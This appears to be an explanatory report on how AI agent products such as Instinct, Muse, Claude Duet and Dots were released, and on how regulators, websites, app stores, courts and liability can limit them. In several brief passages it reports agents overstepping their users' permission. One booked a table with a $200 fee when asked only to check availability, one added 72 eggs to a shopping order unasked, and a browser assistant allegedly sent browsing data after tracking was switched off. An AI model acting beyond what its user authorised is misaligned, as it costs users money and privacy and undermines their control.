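Instinct, the startup whose popularity reportedly worried Mark Zuckerberg, has kept its agent free but closed to the general public. When it expanded access in August 2026, it gave each user five invitations, and some appeared for sale on eBay, according to Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*. In late November, the service was still in beta, and people could join only by invitation or from a waitlist.

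Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, says access is limited because the company is still adding computing capacity, according to OKdiario's *Instinct, el asistente con IA al que le escribes por WhatsApp*. This is plausible, since the company said in an interview in Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026) that a proactive agent needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an AI that only responds to requests. Invitations can also make a product more desirable, as the eBay listings suggest, but there is no evidence that Instinct chose them for that reason.

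An invitation system doesn't by itself keep a release small for long, although Instinct can slow its intake by issuing fewer invitations. If 1,000 people each invite five others, and the newcomers do the same, there will be 156,000 users after three rounds. At Instinct's reported growth rate of about 10% a day, its user base would grow about 17-fold in 30 days. The system also doesn't select people who understand the risks, because it admits friends of existing users and anyone willing to buy an invitation on eBay.

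Instinct's agent has broad powers despite its limited audience. It can use a customer's bank card and read the verification codes that websites send, according to Huxiu, whereas Meta tries to filter those codes out before they reach Muse. Instinct says one system screens what comes in and another checks what the agent is about to do, but an early user's experience suggests that the checks did not always work. Jason Yeh, an investor, said he asked the agent to look for available dinner reservations and it booked a table with a $200 cancellation fee, according to International Business Times' *AI Assistant Startup Instinct Rockets to $2.5 Billion Valuation in Weeks*.

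Instinct also has commercial reasons to encourage broad access to users' accounts. It plans to earn a commission on purchases, and it says that 80% of users stay once they have connected their most important accounts. This doesn't show that connecting accounts makes people stay, since those who already like the agent are more likely to trust it with a bank card. But if the company believes that it does, it will want users to connect more of them. Investors rewarded the company's growth, valuing it at $2.5 billion in August and $10 billion a month later.

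### Comparing the decisions

The table includes Muse for comparison. "None reported" means none appear in the coverage discussed here, so a developer may have rules or test results that are not listed here.

| Product | First audience | Actions it may not take | Published safety evidence | Stated reason for the timing | Later expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, 2025) | Pro subscribers, with Plus soon afterwards | Bank transfers and some other high-stakes tasks | A report on its risks and safeguards | To learn from real use | OpenAI has since withdrawn it |
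| Dots (OpenAI, 2026) | Pro and Business Premium subscribers in selected markets | Changing anything during research it starts by itself, according to Huxiu | Test results for the model GPT-6 Astra | None reported for starting with expensive plans; feedback for later stages | Plus subscribers and Europe after nine weeks; no date for free users |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic, 2026) | US subscribers from a waitlist | Trading securities; moving money between accounts | Said it had run attack tests and an outside penetration test; no results at launch | To collect feedback, especially on when it should send messages | More invitations in waves |
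| Gemini Spark, later Tasks (Google, 2026) | US subscribers of the top plan | None reported; asks before purchases | A description of its isolated virtual machine | None reported | Free in six countries after six months, then in 190 |
| Personalised Siri (Apple, 2026) | Users of Apple devices | None reported | None reported | The first version was not good enough | Not reported |
| Recall (Microsoft, 2024–25) | Volunteer testers, instead of all buyers of new computers | Takes no actions for the user | A description of the redesign; said an outside firm had tested it | Security and quality | General release five months after testers got it |
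| Instinct (Instinct, 2026) | People with an invitation or from a waitlist | None reported | The company's description of its checks | Limited computing capacity | Larger numbers, still by invitation in November |
| Muse (Meta, 2026) | All adults in the US | None reported; asks before sensitive actions | A description of its protections; later, the results of its bug bounty | Extra security work before launch | More countries within weeks |

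OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released most of their agents to paying users first. This limits the number of early users, but all three companies sell subscriptions, so they would have had a reason to do it even if their agents were perfectly safe. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising and wants a commission on purchases, opened Muse to everyone. Each company's choice of first users therefore seems to depend at least as much on how it makes money as on how much risk it saw.

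Companies that release an agent to a small audience also do not always limit what it can do. Anthropic restricted both audience and permissions, but Instinct gave a small group an agent that could do a great deal. Google, by contrast, released a limited version worldwide and offered phone calls and payments only to Americans. A regulator or customer who asked only how many people had access would miss these differences.

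Almost all the published evidence describes protections or reports tests of a model. None of these developers appears to have published how often its finished agent took an action that its user had not authorised. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra come closest, but they cover the model, not the finished agent. Without figures for finished agents, readers cannot check whether each expansion followed an improvement in safety.

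Comparing the cautious companies with the bold ones by their publicised failures can mislead, because it ignores how many users each agent has. Muse has had many more publicised failures than Duet, which Anthropic released more slowly, but Muse also has far more users. Suppose Duet has 20,000 users and Muse 2.5 million, and each agent causes one newsworthy failure a month for every 100,000 users. Muse would cause an average of 25 newsworthy failures a month, and Duet 0.2. Duet would have an 82% chance of causing none in a given month, even though it was as dangerous as Muse. If Duet were twice as dangerous as Muse, the chance would still be 67%.

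The users and tasks differ as well. A professional who asks Duet for a sales forecast may notice an error that a Muse user with no technical experience would miss. A mistaken forecast is also less likely to make the news than a stranger turning up at somebody's door, and journalists pay more attention to Meta than to a preview with a waitlist.

Delay can appear to make products worse, because companies are most likely to postpone the ones with known problems. Microsoft held Recall back because researchers had found a flaw, and Apple held Siri back because it did not work well enough. Even if either had drawn more complaints than a product released on time, that would not show that the delay did harm. The fair comparison is with the same product released on its original date, which nobody can observe. Microsoft's changes to Recall are good evidence that waiting helped, because they fixed a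 flaw that researchers had demonstrated. There is no comparable record of what the delays to other products achieved.

Google released the same agent to several groups in turn, so it could produce better evidence than a comparison between companies by publishing the number of unauthorised actions per million tasks at each stage. A rise after November might still come from less experienced users or from the change to Gemini 4 Hydrogen. To separate the two, Google would need to keep a random group of existing subscribers on the old model for a few weeks and compare their results with those of subscribers who had switched.

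## Who outside the company can stop, limit or reverse a release?

No regulator in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States has to approve an ordinary personal agent before the public gets it. Outsiders therefore act mostly after a launch. Regulators can investigate, websites can block the agent, Apple and Google can remove its app from their stores, and users can sue.

### What regulators can do

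European regulators get most of their power over agents from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in almost the same form after leaving the EU, applies to companies that handle personal data. A company planning something likely to put people at high risk must first assess the dangers in writing. If it can't reduce them enough, it has to consult the regulator, which normally has eight weeks to reply and can forbid the plan. But the company makes the assessment itself, so if it decides its safeguards are good enough, it can launch without consulting the regulator.

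Regulators can also stop a service that is already running. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks while it improved its privacy notices and added age checks.

The GDPR doesn't cover what people do for purely personal purposes. If a man connects his inbox to an agent, a friend who has emailed him can't use the GDPR against him. She may be able to make the agent's developer disclose and delete the data it holds about her, but only if she finds out that he uses the agent.

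The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to listed "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. A household assistant is not on that list, and even developers of listed systems mostly check their own compliance. The Act does require developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, which would help a restaurant called by an agent.

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, for example if a company promises that its agent will ask before buying things and the agent doesn't. A settlement with the FTC that took effect in 2020 requires Meta to review the privacy risks of every new product before launch and record its decisions, but the FTC does not have to approve the result.

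### Why Britain came before the EU

British regulators influenced Meta's Muse before its launch on 24 November 2026, although the launch did not need their approval. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, told Meta that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme.

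The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, persuaded Meta to make Muse's terms fairer, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said it now needed to examine how Muse worked in practice. Meta had reason to cooperate, because the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and the privacy regulator can fine it up to 4%.

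In September, a column in The Journal said there was no indication when, or whether, Muse would clear regulatory hurdles for European users. Meta does not appear to have explained publicly why Britain came first, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The GDPR alone does not explain it well, since Britain has nearly the same rules. The number of regulators may have mattered, because Meta could deal with one privacy regulator in Britain, whereas in the EU the Irish authority takes the lead and other countries' authorities can object to its decisions.

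Meta also has to comply with EU laws that Britain doesn't have, such as the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Markets Act restricts how a few very large companies, including Meta, combine personal data from their different services, which could complicate an agent that people use inside WhatsApp. OpenAI, which is not one of those companies, opened dots to the EU and Britain on the same day.

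Meta's earlier AI assistant also reached Britain before the EU. Meta postponed it in Europe in June 2024, after the Irish regulator asked the company to delay training its models on Europeans' posts, then released it in Britain that October and in the EU the following March. It is therefore plausible that regulation also explains why Muse reached Britain first. A shortage of computers could also have contributed, because Mark Zuckerberg had called capacity the main constraint on Muse's expansion and the EU has more than six times as many people as Britain.

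### When a website turns an agent away

Websites can act much faster than regulators. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after its launch. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Meta had declined Amazon's request to be removed from Muse. Resy had already suspended a customer whose agent checked for tables too often.

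Amazon cites security, saying that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details and collected data from their accounts. Muse can open account pages and order histories if its user tells it to, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. If Muse mishandled that information, customers might blame Amazon. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

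Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping agents out. It complains that they bypass the personalised parts of its pages. The AI company Perplexity, which Amazon has sued over a similar agent, says Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon has its own shopping agents, including one that buys from other companies' sites. Amazon says this agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

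TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has indicated that it is talking to other companies that want to run shopping agents, according to The Indian Express. The terms of any deal would help to show which motive matters more. Amazon's stated reason will look sincere if it admits every agent that identifies itself and passes a security test, but the block will look more like a bargaining tactic if it admits only companies that pay it or show its adverts.

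Blocking can discourage agents from identifying themselves, because those that do are the easiest to block. It also protects only the site that does it, so Amazon's block doesn't help a user whose agent sends her address to a stranger.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's shop. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, a federal judge in California issued a temporary order banning the assistant from Amazon's site, but the ban was on hold during Perplexity's appeal.

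The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order on 4 August. The case depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own computer, but its assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible because its servers directed the assistant. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address without Apple accessing the shop's computers.

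Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, concluded for the court that the user had accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. He added that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity get in. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

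The decision does not give agents a general right to shop anywhere. Smith left open whether a developer could be liable under other laws for an agent's actions, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Amazon's message to Muse users therefore cites its conditions of use. On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

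Muse may be in a weaker position than Comet under the hacking law because it browses from a virtual machine in Meta's data centre, so a computer run by Meta contacts the shop. Meta could reply that each machine works for one user, who chose the task, but it could not rely on the court's point about servers that never communicated.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. In the latest ruling, on or shortly before 1 December, the trial judge dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

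### What Apple and Google control

Apple reviews every app before it enters the App Store. For many agents, this is the closest thing to approval before launch. Since November 2025, Apple's rules have also required apps to get permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. But a reviewer can examine only what the app does at the time of review. Most of Muse runs on Meta's computers, so Meta can change how Muse behaves without sending Apple a new version.

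If Apple or Google removed Muse from its store, new users could not install it there, but existing copies would normally keep working. People could also still use Muse through its website or WhatsApp, which Punto Informatico's *Meta Muse arriva nel Regno Unito, ma le autorità vigilano* lists as ways to reach it. For some apps distributed outside the App Store, Apple can go further and revoke the certificate they need to run. In January 2019, it revoked one that Facebook had used to distribute a data-collecting app, which also stopped Facebook's internal iPhone apps from working.

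Operating systems allow more precise limits. iPhones, for instance, blocked Muse from reading Signal messages but not from booking a table. Apple and Google could use such limits to protect people who have never installed an agent. They could also use them to favour their own assistants, Siri and Gemini Spark (renamed Tasks in November), so a developer would want the same rules to apply to those assistants too.

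### Who pays for the wrong ticket?

Suppose an American asks her agent to buy a flight for Friday 12 March, and it buys a non-refundable $300 ticket for 19 March. US airlines generally have to let passengers cancel within 24 hours if they booked at least a week ahead, but she doesn't notice the mistake until three days after booking.

Her claim against the airline is weak. Nearly all American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a binding contract without a person reviewing its actions. The Act lets people avoid the effects of some mistakes, but mainly those they make themselves while using a seller's software that gives them no chance to correct the error. Here her own agent made the mistake, and the airline's page probably showed the date before payment.

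She would have a better argument if the airline had known about the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at the programmer's knowledge and found he had not known the other side was mistaken. An airline has no reason to suspect a mistake when someone buys an ordinary ticket for the wrong Friday. Shoppers in Britain and the EU can cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but this right does not cover plane tickets.

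The payment company will probably refuse as well. Federal law limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but she authorised the agent to use her card. Debit card protections similarly exclude payments by someone the customer gave access to, until she tells the bank to stop them. It is unclear how courts would apply these rules to software. Link's single-use card number doesn't help, because nobody stole the number. A British credit card company shares liability when a seller breaks a contract for something costing more than £100, but this airline has not broken its contract.

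Her claim against the developer depends on what she approved. Meta says Muse asks for the user's approval before making a purchase. If the approval request showed 19 March and she accepted it, her claim is weak. It is much stronger if the request showed 12 March and the agent then bought something else. If the agent never asked, she can argue that the developer's promise was false. In each case she needs a reliable record of any request, which the developer is likely to hold.

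The developer can point to its terms. Muse's terms hold users responsible for what the agent does, though a British court can refuse to enforce a term that is unfair to consumers. The developer can also argue that the agent is the user's tool, as Perplexity did to win its appeal. That argument gives customers more freedom to choose an agent, but if courts extend it to the agent's mistakes, customers could have to pay for them.

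In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a different attempt to avoid blame. Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, so a company that runs an agent can't expect to escape liability by blaming the software. But Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline, while a personal agent acts for its user, so the case does not make a developer liable for every bad purchase an agent makes.

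If the buyer reverses the card payment anyway, the airline can dispute the reversal, cancel the ticket or claim the price from her. She will most likely lose the $300 unless the developer refunds her out of goodwill.

### Can liability make developers careful?

Zuckerberg has argued that companies will regulate themselves partly because they face heavy liability. That is doubtful when each customer loses little. Suppose an agent buys the wrong $300 ticket 100,000 times a year, for a total loss of $30 million. If 2% of the customers make a claim and half of those claims succeed, the developer pays $300,000, or 1% of the loss.

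Now suppose a $5 million improvement would prevent 80% of the mistakes. It would save users $24 million in a year but save the developer only $240,000 in claims. Liability alone would justify the improvement within a year only if the developer had to pay for more than about 21% of the losses (5 ÷ 24). Many people wouldn't bother to claim for small losses. The Week describes an unidentified agent that added 72 eggs to somebody's shopping without being asked, a mistake few people would take to court.

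A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, can make small claims worth bringing. Two users of Perplexity's Comet browser filed a proposed class action against the company on 27 November 2026. They allege that Comet kept sending Perplexity the full address of each page they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that they want $5,000 per violation under a Californian privacy law. If 10,000 people each won that amount for one violation, Perplexity would owe $50 million, even if none of them had lost money.

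The court has not ruled on the allegations or agreed to treat the users as a class. Their case suits a class action because they say the same switch failed in the same way for all of them. Claims over wrong tickets are harder to combine because each buyer gave different instructions and approved a different request. Many American consumer contracts also require customers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator.

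Class actions can be slow too. In September 2025, a jury ordered Google to pay $425.7 million for collecting data from people who had switched off a tracking feature, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. The alleged collection had gone on for eight years, and Google has appealed. The threat of such a verdict may make a company more careful with privacy settings, but it won't quickly stop a product already causing harm.

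Liability works worst when victims can't trace the harm, such as a leak from a friend's agent. New EU rules make some claims easier for products put on the market after 9 December 2026, because they treat software as a product and let courts order a company to disclose evidence. The rules cover injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses, such as when an assistant buys the wrong ticket. They also exclude free open-source software developed outside a business.

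A regulator can deal with thousands of small losses better than individual claims can, because it can demand records from the developer and act on all the losses at once. Liability is more useful against rare, expensive and well-documented failures, such as an agent emptying a savings account after its user has refused permission.

### How to end a service

A company that withdraws a hosted agent has to deal with unfinished tasks as well as switch it off. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, so it may be halfway through chasing a refund or booking a holiday. If it has cancelled a family's old hotel but not yet booked the new one, an abrupt shutdown leaves them with nowhere to stay. The table lists the steps of an orderly withdrawal and what happens to each when the agent is open source.

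| Step | Hosted agent | Open-source agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new work | The developer blocks new users and turns off scheduled tasks | Each copy runs until its user stops it |
| Settle unfinished tasks | The developer completes or cancels them, or gives users a list | Only the user can see what is under way |
| Revoke access | The developer deletes stored logins and disconnects accounts; users check that it has worked | Each user has to find and cancel the agent's access |
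| Return data | The developer lets users download their records | The user normally has them already |
| Delete data | The developer erases the virtual machines and, later, the backups | The author cannot reach data on other people's computers |
| Tell those affected | The developer contacts users and partner businesses | The author may not know who the users are |

The developer should normally settle unfinished tasks before revoking an agent's access, because an agent that has lost access to a hotel account can't cancel the booking. But if attackers are using the agent to steal mail, the developer should revoke access immediately, even though some tasks will fail.

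Deleting everything at once could also destroy evidence that users need, such as the record of the approval request sent to the buyer of the wrong ticket. A company could keep such records separately for a fixed period and delete the rest. Even then, deleting a conversation doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Muse's users can choose whether Meta may train models on their conversations, so this would be less of a concern for those who refused.

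A court or regulator can order a company to stop, limit or reverse a release, and fine it if it refuses. Nobody could carry out such an order for an open-source agent like OpenClaw, because its author can't recall the copies. Employers can ban the program from office computers, and the company that supplies the model behind it can refuse to serve it, but a determined user can switch to a model that runs on her own computer. Websites would struggle to recognise the agent if it uses her ordinary browser at a human pace.
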